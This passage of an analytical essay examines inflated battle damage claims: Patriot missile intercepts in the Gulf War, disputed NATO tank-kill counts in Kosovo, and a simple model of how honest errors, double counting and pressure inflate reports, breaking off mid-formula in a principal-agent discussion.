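These figures don't all measure the same thing. Aspin counted missiles intercepted over Saudi Arabia but warheads intercepted over Israel. A Patriot could intercept a missile without protecting anyone on the ground, because the warhead might still fall and explode.

The Army's later assessment used three categories. A "warhead kill" meant Patriot had made the Scud's warhead explode or burn in the air, or had turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant Patriot had diverted the Scud and nothing in the defended area suffered significant damage. "No kill" meant the warhead had exploded on the ground with full force and done significant damage.

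Under the revised assessment, the Army claimed a warhead kill in 52 per cent of engagements (cases in which Patriots fired at a Scud). George Lewis and Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a total of 46 engagements, which gives about 24 warhead kills. Three more engagements were mission kills.

The revisions mattered to Patriot's makers, and also to military planners and the allied governments that bought it, who needed to know how many incoming missiles would get through. Patriot's reputation had also helped the Pentagon justify spending on improvements to the system and on a missile defence for the United States.

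### Why a Patriot could record a kill and miss

The Iraqi missiles tended to break up as they fell back through the atmosphere, so a Patriot battery might detect a warhead section along with pieces of fuel tank and other debris. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot During the 1991 Gulf War*, cite a trade newspaper's report that, of the 158 Patriots fired in the war, about 24 were launched by accident at empty sky, 47 at debris, and only about 87 at Scuds.

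When a Patriot exploded near an object the battery's computer was tracking as a missile, the computer displayed a "probable kill". This showed that the fuze had worked, but not whether the object was the warhead or whether the explosion had damaged it. Patriot's chief engineer told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, that the fuze could go off at up to six times the required miss distance. At that range the chance of destroying the target was very low or zero, but the system would still record a kill.

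People watching from outside had no better way of knowing whether a Patriot had hit its target. A Patriot that failed to find its target destroyed itself after a set delay, so viewers on the ground or watching on television saw an explosion high in the sky near the incoming missile. Lewis and Postol thought many of the clear misses they found on videotape were Patriots that had destroyed themselves in this way.

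### Hildreth's examination of the Army's evidence

The House subcommittee that commissioned Hildreth's study wanted to know whether the Army had good grounds for its high numbers of Scuds destroyed by Patriot. Hildreth went through the evidence that the Army had presented to congressional staff for each engagement, but did not try to produce his own count.

Much of the evidence for the Patriot claims was missing. Printed radar tracking data existed for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, partly because an operator had to press a button during the attack to get a printout. The data showed a Patriot exploding near its target in only one case. The Army said it had relied on battalion reports for about a quarter of its claimed kills, but the files contained such reports for only one engagement.

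The Army apparently filled most of these gaps with an informal summary that its staff in Texas had compiled during the war. This summary listed about 30 per cent more warhead kills than the Army eventually claimed. When Hildreth compared the Army's verdicts with the summary, he found grounds to question more than 40 per cent of them. He suspected that if the Army had any consistent way of resolving contradictions, it was to prefer whichever source pointed to a kill.

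Memory was also a problem because several of the Army's sources were accounts people gave after the event. Hildreth cited the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. The ship's officers misremembered basic facts, including whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and investigators could correct them only because the ship's radar had recorded the flight. According to Lewis and Postol, Army units used digital recorders in only three of roughly 47 Patriot engagements and filmed none.

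The weakest step in the Army's reasoning was to treat a report from its Ballistic Research Laboratory that mentioned no ground damage as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. The laboratory's investigators had examined sites days or weeks after the attacks and had not searched everywhere a warhead might have fallen. In about a fifth of the claimed kills, the warhead could have fallen on open or thinly populated land. Saudi officials had also announced early in the war that they would limit public discussion of Scud damage.

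A warhead could also fail to explode for reasons unconnected with Patriot. John Conyers, who chaired the House committee, later wrote that some Scuds had arrived with concrete in the warhead, little explosive, or broken wires in the fuze. The Army counted several of these as warhead kills because a Patriot had been fired at them. On 19 January, before any Patriot battery in Israel was working, a Scud warhead went through a building in Tel Aviv and ended up intact in a ground-floor jewellery shop. Under its rule, the Army could have counted this as a kill if a Patriot had been fired at the Scud.

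Hildreth found evidence for every stage of the engagement in only about a third of the claimed warhead kills. He considered that evidence credible enough at every stage in just one case, and he told the committee that the Army's data would support a claim of only one warhead kill. Patriot may have destroyed more, and Hildreth wrote that the Army's claims might turn out to be right. He also noted an engagement that the Army had recorded as a failure but could have scored as a success under its own rules. He suggested adding categories for probable kills, probable misses and unknown results, since the Army's three categories did not allow for uncertainty.

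The Army later sorted its warhead kills by how confident it was in them. GAO reviewed these ratings in September 1992 and asked what "high confidence" meant. Patriot's deputy project manager replied that it meant only that the Army's scorers were more confident about these engagements than about others, not that the Army was absolutely confident the verdict was correct. Readers of the Army's claims would surely have taken the phrase to mean more.

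### The news videos and the Army's reply

Lewis and Postol looked for evidence that the Army had not used. They collected tapes, some unedited, from ABC and the Washington public station WETA, and went through the engagements frame by frame. An engagement lasted about 25 seconds, from the first Patriot launch to the Scud's impact.

A camera cannot show what happened between two frames, so to judge a miss they compared the gap between the Patriot's explosion and the Scud with the distance the Scud moved between frames. In one example, the gap measured about 6 millimetres on the screen. The Scud took nine frames to travel the same distance, or about 0.7 millimetres per frame, so the gap was about nine times the uncertainty.

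Analysts at White Sands Missile Range, where the Army tests missiles, replied in a report that news videos were useless for deciding whether a Patriot had hit. The range's high-speed cameras and other instruments can measure a miss to within 0.3 metres. Raytheon, which made the Patriot, also disputed the video evidence, as did Peter Zimmerman in a report for the House committee.

The Army was right that an ordinary news camera can't confirm a hit, because an explosion and a Scud that appear in the same place on the screen may be far apart, one behind the other. But a flat picture can't make two close objects look far apart, so a gap of nine times the uncertainty is good evidence of a miss, even on a poor tape. The Army's objection would also be stronger if its own evidence had been better than the tapes.

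Patriot's defenders also argued that a few fragments might have disabled a warhead without setting it off, so that it landed as a dud. Lewis and Postol accepted that this was possible but knew of no mechanism that would make it happen often.

The tapes are also a direct test of the Army's assumption that no reported damage meant no explosion. They show seven Scud warheads exploding in or near Riyadh. Three of the explosions led to reports of casualties and damaged buildings, three did not, and one probably did not. If Patriots had engaged all seven, anyone relying on damage reports could have counted the other four as destroyed. Hildreth had been willing to accept the Army's assumption for densely built areas, but it seems to have failed more often than it held in Riyadh, a large city.

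The videos cannot give a success rate for the whole war. Lewis and Postol had none from King Khalid Military City, a large Saudi base that Iraq often targeted, and only a few from Haifa. News editors had also cut many clips to the most dramatic moments.

An average for the whole war may also be unfair to the crews, because Patriot's performance probably changed. Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriot units in Israel, testified that his crews discovered within three days that their new software was flawed. He said its designers had prepared for a missile that flew like a fastball, but Iraq's wobbled unpredictably, like a knuckleball. From 26 January the batteries in Israel switched from automatic to semi-automatic operation, which let the crews fire only at the fastest-falling object, the warhead section. Heebner said that this and other changes stopped the problems. His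 account is plausible, and Hildreth also recommended studying the results over time, but it does not establish how many warheads Patriot destroyed.

### The 1997 review of the air campaign

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared the Pentagon's and manufacturers' postwar claims with the best available data on the whole air campaign. It found that several major groups of targets had suffered less damage than the Pentagon had told Congress in its official report on the war. It also found that many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

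GAO found that the campaign clearly succeeded against oil and electricity targets, but had less success against air defences, communications and transport routes. It attributed some of the shortfall to commanders' tactics. Because they expected to win, commanders could put pilots' survival first and have them release weapons from medium or high altitude. Losses were historically low, but bombs were less accurate and crews had more trouble identifying targets, which also made their claims less reliable.

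Wartime briefings also overstated the damage to Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. *Air Power--No Magic Bullet*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, noted that UN inspectors found many of the sites only slightly damaged and that some had apparently been unknown to the planners. Even an assessor who checks every bombed building will overestimate the damage to such a programme if half of it is at other sites. GAO listed nuclear-related sites, mobile launchers and the Republican Guard among the targets where success was hardest to measure.

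## How many tanks did NATO destroy in Kosovo?

NATO destroyed at least 14 tanks in Kosovo, the number of wrecks its own surveyors found, and probably not many more. Its aircraft hit other tanks, perhaps dozens, but nobody has established how badly they were damaged. In September 1999 NATO settled on a total of 93, which counts successful strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, whether or not the strikes destroyed them.

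After the Gulf War, analysts estimated tank losses mainly from photographs. In Kosovo, NATO troops moved in as the Yugoslav army left, so surveyors could inspect the craters in person. They found far fewer wrecks than people expected from the wartime announcements, and people have argued about the reason since.

### Eight figures

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, from 24 March to 9 June 1999, to make President Slobodan Milosevic end his forces' violence against the Albanian majority in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the American government, produced two studies of the campaign for rival armed services: *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002) for the Army and *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) for the Air Force.

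The tanks were hard to find. Because NATO had ruled out a ground invasion, Yugoslav units could scatter their armour under trees and in villages, and still send a few soldiers in one vehicle to terrorise a settlement. Pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 per cent of the time.

The most detailed figures come from a dispute between journalists. In May 2000 John Barry, Newsweek's national security correspondent, and his colleague Evan Thomas published "The Kosovo Cover-Up", which accused the Air Force of suppressing the survey. Stephen Aubin defended NATO's count in Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). The magazine published Barry's reply and Aubin's answer together in *Letters* (2000).

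| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Hits that pilots claimed | Air Force Magazine |
| 124 | Claims that the U.S. Air Force's European headquarters thought plausible | Air Force Magazine |
| 110 | Claims that NATO's Joint Analysis Center thought plausible | Air Force Magazine |
| About 120 | Tanks that the Pentagon announced as destroyed in June 1999 | Lambeth |
| 93 | Successful strikes that NATO validated by September 1999 | Lambeth |
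| 26 | Wrecks that surveyors found in July 1999 (14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns) | Air Force Magazine |
| 13 | Tanks lost, according to the Serb general in command | Air Force Magazine |
| 9 | Fall in the number of tanks that Yugoslavia declared under an arms-control agreement | Nardulli and colleagues |

The first six figures include self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, while the last two cover only tanks. Most of the figures could be true at the same time because they measure different things. The exception is the June announcement of 120 destroyed tanks, which NATO abandoned within three months.

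### What officials announced

At the end of April, officials conceded that the Yugoslav army still had 80 to 90 per cent of its tanks. NATO later credited the first 38 days of bombing with destroying only 11. In April, General Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, advised reporters not to get into "battle damage bean counting" (Kozaryn, *Allied Force Chief Cites Success*).

The totals rose in May, but officials variously described the targets as struck, damaged or destroyed. Major General Walter Jertz, a NATO spokesman, announced that aircraft had "struck" 312 tanks, guns and armoured personnel carriers, about a third of the heavy forces in Kosovo, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. According to Lambeth, Jertz claimed on 19 May that NATO had destroyed a third of the tanks and artillery. Four days later President Clinton said that NATO had damaged or destroyed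 a third of the 1,100 armoured vehicles in Kosovo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions Surface Over NATO's Revised Take on the War in Kosovo*, published a year later.

The Pentagon gave its own totals on 10 June, the day after the bombing stopped. Its slide listed tanks, personnel carriers and artillery without specifying whether aircraft had destroyed, damaged or only attacked them. But at the same briefing, Defense Secretary William Cohen spoke of "destroying" more than a third of the armoured vehicles, and an Air Force general spoke of "kills". NATO at first claimed to have disabled 150 of an estimated 400 tanks, and Clark cut this to 110 after concluding that many had been decoys.

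On 16 June Lieutenant General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the Yugoslav Third Army in Kosovo, said he had lost 13 tanks, six personnel carriers and 27 artillery pieces. He also said his side had shot down 47 NATO aircraft, although NATO had lost only two to enemy fire. That exaggeration made his loss figures hard to trust. But reporters had watched his troops leave Kosovo in good order and good spirits, and NATO needed a better answer than its June estimate.

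### The ground survey

In July, Clark sent the Munitions Effectiveness Assessment Team into Kosovo. Nardulli and colleagues describe 30 members, mostly Americans with three French officers and one Italian, whose specialties included intelligence and bomb disposal. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 35 members and Lambeth reports 67, perhaps because he also counted people who supported the fieldwork. The team travelled by helicopter and on foot to more than 400 sites, some of them fixed targets.

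Accounts also differ on how much of the list the investigators covered. Barry and RAND's study for the Army say the investigators went to nearly every place where a pilot had reported hitting a vehicle. Lambeth says they investigated about 60 per cent of the claimed hits on mobile targets. If he is right, and the other sites were like the ones they saw, a complete survey would have found about 43 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns instead of 26, which is still less than half of the 93 NATO claimed.

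Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, the team's deputy leader, said, "Our job was not to account for successful strikes." The team was there to study how well the bombs and fuzes had worked and what equipment remained. Barry wrote that Clark had sent it precisely to test the Serb claims of light losses, but the team's written instructions support Duvall. They put the validation of NATO's damage assessments "beyond the scope of this survey". Even so, the surveyors would have recognised a burned-out tank if they had seen one.

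Besides the tanks and self-propelled guns, they reported 18 destroyed personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. Almost all the wrecks they found were beside or near roads. This makes it less likely that the Serbs hauled away many other wrecks, because a recovery crew would presumably start with the vehicles that were easiest to reach. More likely, pilots could see and identify vehicles on roads, but among the trees they were often bombing decoys or empty positions. Haun, the A-10 pilot who later revisited his targets, noted that the Serbs had put many decoys away from the main roads.

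The evidence from Mount Pastrik was particularly bad for NATO. The Kosovo Liberation Army began an offensive in May that forced Yugoslav troops to bring their armour together in the open, and B-52 bombers attacked the area. Admiral James Ellis, who commanded the American task force, thought air strikes had been effective against armour only after this offensive began. At Clark's press conference in September, a pilot said that bombing in the area had destroyed "quite a few vehicles". The surveyors searched the ground extensively and found no destroyed equipment or fragments of it. The Serbs had less time to remove wreckage after these strikes than after the attacks in April, because these came late in the war.

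### The Kosovo Strike Assessment

The survey then became one source for a much larger study. Brigadier General John Corley of the U.S. Air Force had 200 people working around the clock for nine weeks to check whether a second source supported each of 1,955 mission reports.

Corley later described to Pentagon reporters how his analysts built a case. Where a pilot had claimed a tank, surveyors might find a crater with shrapnel and oil in it, and scars in the earth where something heavy had been dragged to the road. A satellite image taken before the attack might show a tank in the tree line, and cockpit video might show a bomb landing at the same coordinates. A reconnaissance aircraft might have photographed the damaged tank afterwards, and a forward air controller who flew over the area every day might have noticed two or three days later that it was gone.

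A strike with that much evidence would be convincing, but most of the validated strikes had much less. Fifty-five per cent had only one source besides the crew's report.

The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* breaks down the 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. Wrecks on the ground accounted for 26, and other evidence supported another 67. Nineteen were duplicates, nine had struck decoys, and analysts could not confirm the remaining 60.

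These five groups add up to 181, so none of the claims was classed as a simple miss. Any miss that the analysts could not prove would have gone into the group of 60. But Aubin wrote that aircraft had "probably" hit those 60 tanks too, and took this as a sign of how conservative Corley's team had been. If he were right, pilots attacking from 15,000 feet would have hit a real vehicle every time they claimed one, apart from the nine decoys, which is very hard to believe.

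The number of decoys also looks low. Clark had reduced NATO's first total from 150 tanks to 110, and he attributed the cut to decoys. The Serbs made dummy tanks from milk-carton material and angled the chimneys of wood stoves to look like gun barrels. They put containers of water inside some decoys so that the sun-warmed water would show up on infrared sensors. The analysts may have caught all the decoys in the validated group, but they could not have done so from cockpit video alone.

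### Where 93 came from

Barry and Aubin also disagreed about how the assessors reached their total. Barry, citing documents from the Air Force's European headquarters, wrote that Corley's team could make a case for only 77 tanks. It reached 93, he said, by reclassifying 16 strikes in a "final flurry" after first logging them as repeat hits.

Aubin replied that the 77 strikes were in addition to the 26 wrecks the surveyors had found, and that the analysts had then subtracted ten tanks they had counted twice.

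26 + 77 − 10 = 93

Both men were therefore adding 16 (26 minus 10) to 77. In Aubin's version, the 16 were burned-out vehicles that surveyors had seen, while in Barry's they were relabeled repeat hits. Aubin's version fits the September briefing more easily, because subtracting the ten duplicates from 77 leaves 67, the number NATO gave then for strikes that had other supporting evidence but no wreck. Barry's could also fit if the 77 already included the wrecks.

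If the ten were on both lists, as Aubin's sum suggests, the other sources had detected only ten of the 26 vehicles that were certainly destroyed. That would support NATO's argument that its rules excluded some real kills.

Barry had a stronger case on artillery. Pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, and the Joint Analysis Center thought they might have struck 341 at most. Corley's team validated 389. The surveyors had excluded artillery positions because nobody could confirm that the positions had contained guns. In his answer, Aubin repeated the figure of 389 but did not explain why it exceeded the Center's maximum.

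They also gave conflicting figures for the weapons. According to Barry, NATO aimed 956 munitions at tanks, of which only 40 were precision-guided. Aubin wrote that the Air Force credited 81.7 per cent of its tank kills to precision weapons. That would be 76 of the 93 tanks, more than 40 weapons could have destroyed if each hit only one. Either one of these figures is wrong or the two men were counting different things.

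### What "successful strike" meant

According to Nardulli and colleagues, each of the 93 was a "successful strike", meaning that an aircraft had delivered its weapons on what appeared to be a valid target and that two sources had confirmed this. The definition did not require the target to be destroyed or even damaged. For the 67 strikes without wrecks, Lambeth says there were indications that a weapon "may have hit a valid target".

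In June, the Pentagon announced that 120 tanks had been destroyed. In September, NATO announced 93 successful strikes on tanks. Readers naturally compared the two numbers, so the estimate appeared to have fallen by less than a quarter. Mark Laity, a NATO spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that damage in earlier wars had sometimes been overstated by three or four times, and NATO argued that its own correction was much smaller.

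But the number of tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO could show to be destroyed had fallen from 120 in June to 26. The first figure was more than four and a half times the second, so by this comparison NATO did no better than its predecessors. The comparison is slightly unfair to NATO, because 26 is a minimum and surveyors may have missed some wrecks. It is still fairer than comparing 120 destroyed vehicles with 93 that aircraft had hit but not necessarily destroyed.

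Writers soon dropped the careful wording. The Los Angeles Times reported 93 "destroyed tanks", and Barry called them "confirmed tank kills" while arguing that they were not. Even Aubin, whose case depended on the difference, slipped into writing about "tank kills".

### A flash seen from space

Barry's most damaging point concerned the strikes that had only one source besides the crew's report. In just over four in ten of these, he wrote, that source was an infrared satellite that had detected the bomb's flash. The satellite could confirm that a bomb had exploded, but in most cases it could not show what the bomb had hit.

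If Barry's figures are right, just over a fifth of all the validated strikes rested on a pilot's report and a flash detected by satellite. Neither man gave the share for tanks alone. Aubin answered that Corley placed the single-source strikes in a "definitive" category, in which the second source was strong enough to remove all doubt. A clear video of a missile hitting a tank may do that, but Aubin did not explain how a flash could. Lambeth also mentions validation by satellite flash, but he cites Barry's article, so he doesn't independently confirm it.

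Corley had made his evidence sound better than it was. In September 1999 he told reporters that more than 85 per cent of the time there were three or more sources. When Aubin asked about this, Corley conceded that he had not been very clear. He said he had meant 85 per cent of the better-documented strikes, which were 45 per cent of the total. That makes about 38 per cent of all validated strikes.

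### Did the Serbs remove the missing tanks?

Surveyors never found 67 of the vehicles that aircraft had reportedly hit. The Air Force said the Serbs had taken them away, and it offered several kinds of evidence.

Armies normally clear damaged equipment from a battlefield so that mechanics can repair it or strip it for parts. By the time the surveyors arrived, the most recent strikes were four weeks old and some sites had gone unvisited for three months. Aircrews had repeatedly reported that vehicles they struck one day were gone the next. The Serbs could move equipment under cloud cover, and pilots were reluctant to attack convoys that might include civilians. Corley showed video of transporters carrying personnel carriers and other equipment under tarpaulins. During their withdrawal, from 10 to 20 June, the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters. All 26 wrecks they left behind were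 beyond repair, as one would expect if they had taken everything worth saving.

Haun's experience also supports this explanation. He concluded that, of everything he attacked, the Serbs had abandoned only the vehicles and guns he hit in the last days of the war.

Barry accepted that the Serbs might have removed damaged vehicles, but he didn't believe they would "vacuum every crater". The surveyors had found no debris where tanks were supposed to have been hit. Their draft report, which Barry quoted, recorded no tracks or other signs that equipment had been removed. NATO's intelligence analysts thought they had watched perhaps 90 per cent of the withdrawal, and they had identified only a few damaged vehicles. Barry added that the Air Force had been giving the same explanation since 1944, when Allied teams in Normandy found far fewer wrecks than pilots had claimed.

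Aubin replied that analysts watching the withdrawal could not have seen equipment that had left Kosovo earlier. This is a fair answer for the attacks in March and April, but NATO validated strikes on only 11 tanks before the end of April. The other 82 date from the last six weeks of the war. The Serbs would have had to remove most of the missing vehicles either in those weeks, under the heaviest bombing of the campaign, or during the withdrawal, while NATO was watching.

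Nardulli and colleagues doubted that the Yugoslav army had removed many disabled vehicles. They wrote that the army had few heavy transporters in Kosovo and was constantly exposed to air attack, so it was unclear why it would take risks to recover disabled vehicles. The hundred transporters that Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions may have arrived only for the withdrawal, after the bombing had stopped.

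The two sides contradicted each other about drag marks. Corley told reporters in September that scars in the earth were "clearly evident in multiple examples" where the Serbs had towed equipment to the road. Barry called this a distortion of what the surveyors had reported, and Nardulli and colleagues also say that the team found no drag marks. Rain and traffic could have erased some marks by July. The missing debris is harder to explain, since towing away a shattered tank would not remove the oil, glass and metal around it, though a tank with only a broken track might leave very little.

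RAND suggests that some of the missing tanks never needed a transporter. Some weapons may have landed far enough away to leave the tank unharmed. Others may have broken a track or wrecked an engine, which the crew could repair or replace on the spot. These tanks would have driven out of Kosovo in June with the rest. This explanation fits the lack of drag marks and the good condition of the departing units, but it also means many of the 67 strikes did no lasting harm.

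Counting the tanks that left Kosovo could have helped to check NATO's figure of 93, but Nardulli and colleagues say that nobody did. Lambeth, however, cites a newspaper report that NATO observers saw 220 tanks leave, along with 300 personnel carriers and 308 artillery pieces. If Kosovo had 350 tanks to start with, as Clark estimated, the observers did not see 130 of them leave. Estimates of the starting number range from 300 to 400, so the shortfall could be between 80 and 180. This would include any tanks that the observers missed or that left before June, so the count is consistent with NATO's figure but can't confirm it.

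### Was there a cover-up?

Barry and Thomas based their article on a leaked working draft of the surveyors' findings, dated 3 August 1999 and marked "NATO Confidential". According to Barry, the team had expected to present its report across NATO, but its superiors stopped the briefings. Barry quoted Clark as telling General John Jumper, the U.S. Air Force commander in Europe, that he could not go to NATO's political leaders and admit to a mistake after a "hasty look on the ground".

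Aubin denied that anyone had suppressed anything. He wrote that the draft had gone to the Army, the Defense Secretary's office, the Center for Naval Analyses and congressional auditors. Barry insisted that the auditors had never received it. Lambeth considered the charge of a cover-up "overblown", though he wasn't disinterested, because Corley's office had asked RAND to contribute to the Air Force's assessment of the war.

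The best evidence against a cover-up is that Clark's team itself gave out the embarrassing count of 26 wrecks. The Independent reported it after the September briefing, eight months before the Newsweek article. Newsweek's figure of 14 was lower only because it left out the self-propelled guns.

Barry's criticism of how NATO presented the survey was stronger. In September, NATO told the public about drag marks but did not disclose that the surveyors' draft had recorded none, or how many strikes depended on a satellite flash. The full files stayed classified, so outsiders could not examine the 67 cases one by one. An officer who had reviewed the evidence told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a real stretch" to say all 93 tanks had been struck.

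Newspapers also made too much of remarks by General Michael Jackson, the British commander of the peacekeeping force. He told a parliamentary committee that his troops had not had to clear "hundreds of burned out tank hulks". The Times of London presented this as an admission that NATO had exaggerated. But nobody had claimed hundreds of destroyed tanks, and his remarks were consistent with either 26 or 93.

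### Yugoslavia's own declaration

An agreement signed in Florence in 1996 required Yugoslavia to limit its heavy weapons, declare its holdings every year and allow inspections. Nardulli and colleagues compared the declarations for 1 January 1999 and 1 January 2000, which cover the whole country.

| Equipment | 1999 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,025 | 1,016 | −9 |
| Armoured personnel carriers and infantry combat vehicles | 787 | 767 | −20 |
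| Artillery, excluding mortars | 1,246 | 1,210 | −36 |
| Mortars | 2,167 | 2,188 | +21 |

They warned that the data could not replace battle damage assessment. Yugoslavia might have lied, and holdings change for many reasons besides combat, as the rise in mortars shows. A damaged tank awaiting repair could also have stayed on the list.

The drop in Yugoslavia's declared numbers cannot be a full count of what the bombing destroyed. The surveyors found 14 destroyed tanks, five more than the drop in declared tanks. They also found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, but Yugoslavia declared only one fewer 122-millimetre Gvozdika, the type Haun reported destroying on 8 April and the only self-propelled artillery on the list. Some of the wrecks may have belonged to the Interior Ministry's police or been of types that the agreement did not cover.

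Pavkovic's figures have a similar problem. He admitted to losing 13 tanks and six personnel carriers, while the surveyors found 14 and 18. His tank figure is somewhat credible, but only because the surveyors' count nearly matches it.

### What the evidence supports

Surveyors found 26 wrecks, but they may have missed some, and the Serbs may have removed others. Nardulli and colleagues conclude that the full extent of the damage is uncertain but that the bombing probably destroyed few vehicles beyond those left in Kosovo. This fits the lack of debris, the condition of the departing army and both sets of Yugoslav figures, though these figures may be unreliable.

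The number of vehicles that aircraft damaged is much less certain. Some of the 67 strikes without wrecks must have damaged real tanks, because the best-documented cases had video, photographs and witnesses. Others could have been near misses or hits on undetected decoys. There is no good way to tell how many of the 67 were which, because any damaged tanks went back to Yugoslav depots in 1999, where NATO could not examine them, and the sites had changed by the time surveyors arrived. Publishing the classified files would show how strong the evidence was for each strike, but many files would probably show only that a bomb exploded near something that looked like a tank.

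### Why the services cared

The Air Force could have used a high count as a powerful argument for its budget, and the Army could have used a count near zero to argue that wars still needed soldiers. Grant, who defended NATO's count in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the wrecked tanks "pawns" in this contest.

But officers did not simply take the side of their own service. Clark, an Army general, had the most to gain from a high count because he had insisted on attacking the Yugoslav army in Kosovo. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the Air Force officer who ran the air campaign, had preferred to bomb fixed targets elsewhere in Yugoslavia, so a low count would have supported his view of the strategy but embarrassed his service.

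Other Air Force generals argued the count was irrelevant. General Joseph Ralston, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the tank had become a symbol of the Serb ground forces although it had little to do with ethnic cleansing. When reporters pressed Jumper for the number of tanks destroyed, he answered "enough". Barry called this argument "rubbish" because the Air Force would have to find and hit scattered vehicles again and needed to know how well it could do so.

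Haun agreed with the generals that counting destroyed tanks was the wrong way to measure the bombing. Fear of air attack should make an enemy hide his tanks, so a low count might mean that the attacks were working. But he argued that the bombing had failed against the army in Kosovo because it did not stop the ethnic cleansing.

Although RAND's two studies had rival sponsors, they largely agree about the result. Lambeth, writing for the Air Force, called the attacks on Yugoslav ground units "essentially a failure" and thought most of those flights had wasted munitions. Nardulli and colleagues, writing for the Army, noted that Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting. Both studies blamed the poor result on the lack of a NATO ground threat.

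## Why do reports run high even when few people lie?

Reports can run high without any lying because most attacks on hidden targets fail, and an honest crew will sometimes mistake a failure for a success. If there are enough failures, even occasional mistakes will produce more false claims than there are real kills. Pressure to show results makes this worse, often without anyone deciding to deceive.

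### The arithmetic of honest error

Suppose that crews make N attacks, each with a probability p of destroying its target. They notice and report a share h of the real kills, which is the detection rate. They also report as kills a share f of the attacks that failed, which is the false-claim rate. The expected number of claims is then

N[ph + (1 − p)f]

The first term in the brackets gives the true claims and the second gives the false ones. The table uses invented values of N = 1,000, h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, so crews notice nine kills in ten and mistake one failure in five for a kill.

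| True kill rate (p) | Real kills | True claims | False claims | Total claims | Claims per real kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 450 | 100 | 550 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 90 | 180 | 270 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9 | 198 | 207 | 20.7 |

The crews are equally skilled and equally honest in every row. When half the attacks succeed, they claim only 10 per cent too many kills, but when one in a hundred succeeds, they claim almost 21 times the actual number. Overlooked kills don't offset false claims when kills are rare, because crews can overlook only kills that happened. At p = 0.10 they overlook ten kills and report 180 false ones. With these values of h and f, claims would match kills only if two thirds of all attacks succeeded.

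Between the second row and the third, real kills fall by 90 per cent, but claims fall by less than a quarter. A commander who saw only the claims would hardly notice that the bombing had almost stopped working. Discounting the claims by a fixed fraction would not help much either, because the fraction that correctly reduces 270 claims to 100 would reduce 207 claims to 77, nearly eight times the true figure of ten.

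The hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers resembles the bottom row. If aircrews' 80 or so claims all came from the roughly 215 reported attacks on mobile launchers, and none of those attacks succeeded, the false-claim rate was about 37 per cent. Honest crews could have reached even that high rate if they were blowing up fuel tankers and mistaking them for launchers.

The false-claim rate, f, depends partly on the enemy. Crews seldom report a kill when a bomb falls in an empty field, but they usually do after destroying a tanker or a good decoy, because they saw a vehicle burn. Suppose they claim 10 per cent of ordinary failures and 90 per cent of attacks that destroyed a look-alike. If one failed attack in eight destroys a look-alike, f is 0.2. If the enemy sets out enough decoys to make it one in four, f rises to 0.3, even though crews are just as careful. Decoys also draw attacks away from real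 targets, which lowers p.

### Double counting

The formula works only if no claim is counted twice. But in Kosovo, about a tenth of the claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns were duplicates of other claims.

Double counting multiplies any existing error. If staff enter one claim in five twice, the 270 claims in the table become 324, and the 207 become about 248. Most of the duplicates are copies of false claims, which may look more credible because two reports seem to support them.

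Crews may also claim targets that were already destroyed. A burned-out tank can look intact from the air, so a second crew may attack it and correctly report that it hit a tank. The attack counts as a failure because it destroyed nothing new, but the crew is very likely to claim it as a success. Unless the enemy removes the wrecks, a successful campaign leaves more of them to attack, so this error can grow as the bombing improves.

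### What pressure changes

A pilot who has seen an ambiguous flash has to write something in his mission report. If his squadron is short of kills, he is more likely to call the flash a truck, which raises f. At p = 0.01, raising f from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total from 207 claims to 306, and nine are true in both cases.

Superiors who want a high number also tend to question low ones. American officers in Vietnam described being sent back to recount when their body count disappointed someone, and a superior has little reason to send back a count that pleases him. The effect can be large even if every recount is honest. Suppose reviewers take a second look only at attacks that crews reported as failures. If the second look is as reliable as the first and its mistakes are independent, the share of failed attacks eventually reported as kills rises from 20 to 36 per cent. At p = 0.01, the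 total rises to about 366, because the review finds roughly one real kill that the crews missed and adds about 158 false ones. Reviewers who watch the same video would repeat many of the crews' judgements, so the real increase would be smaller, but the review could still only raise the total.

Staff can raise a total without adding errors by loosening the definition of success from "destroyed" to "damaged", or from "damaged" to "hit". The Air Force's count of trucks "destroyed or damaged" and NATO's count of "successful strikes" both used looser definitions of this kind.

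Promotion can spread the error. If two battalions kill the same number of enemy soldiers but one mistakes more of its failures for kills, that battalion will appear to be fighting better. Its commander is then more likely to be promoted, and the officers who serve under him learn to treat reports like his as the standard.

### Rewarding the part that can be counted

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled why people neglect work that nobody measures. An employer, called the principal, wants an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance, and divides his effort among the tasks. With only one task, the bonus would just make him work harder, but when a measured and an unmeasured task compete for his time, it also makes him take effort away from the unmeasured one.

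If the principal can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, and the agent would do some of both, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂)

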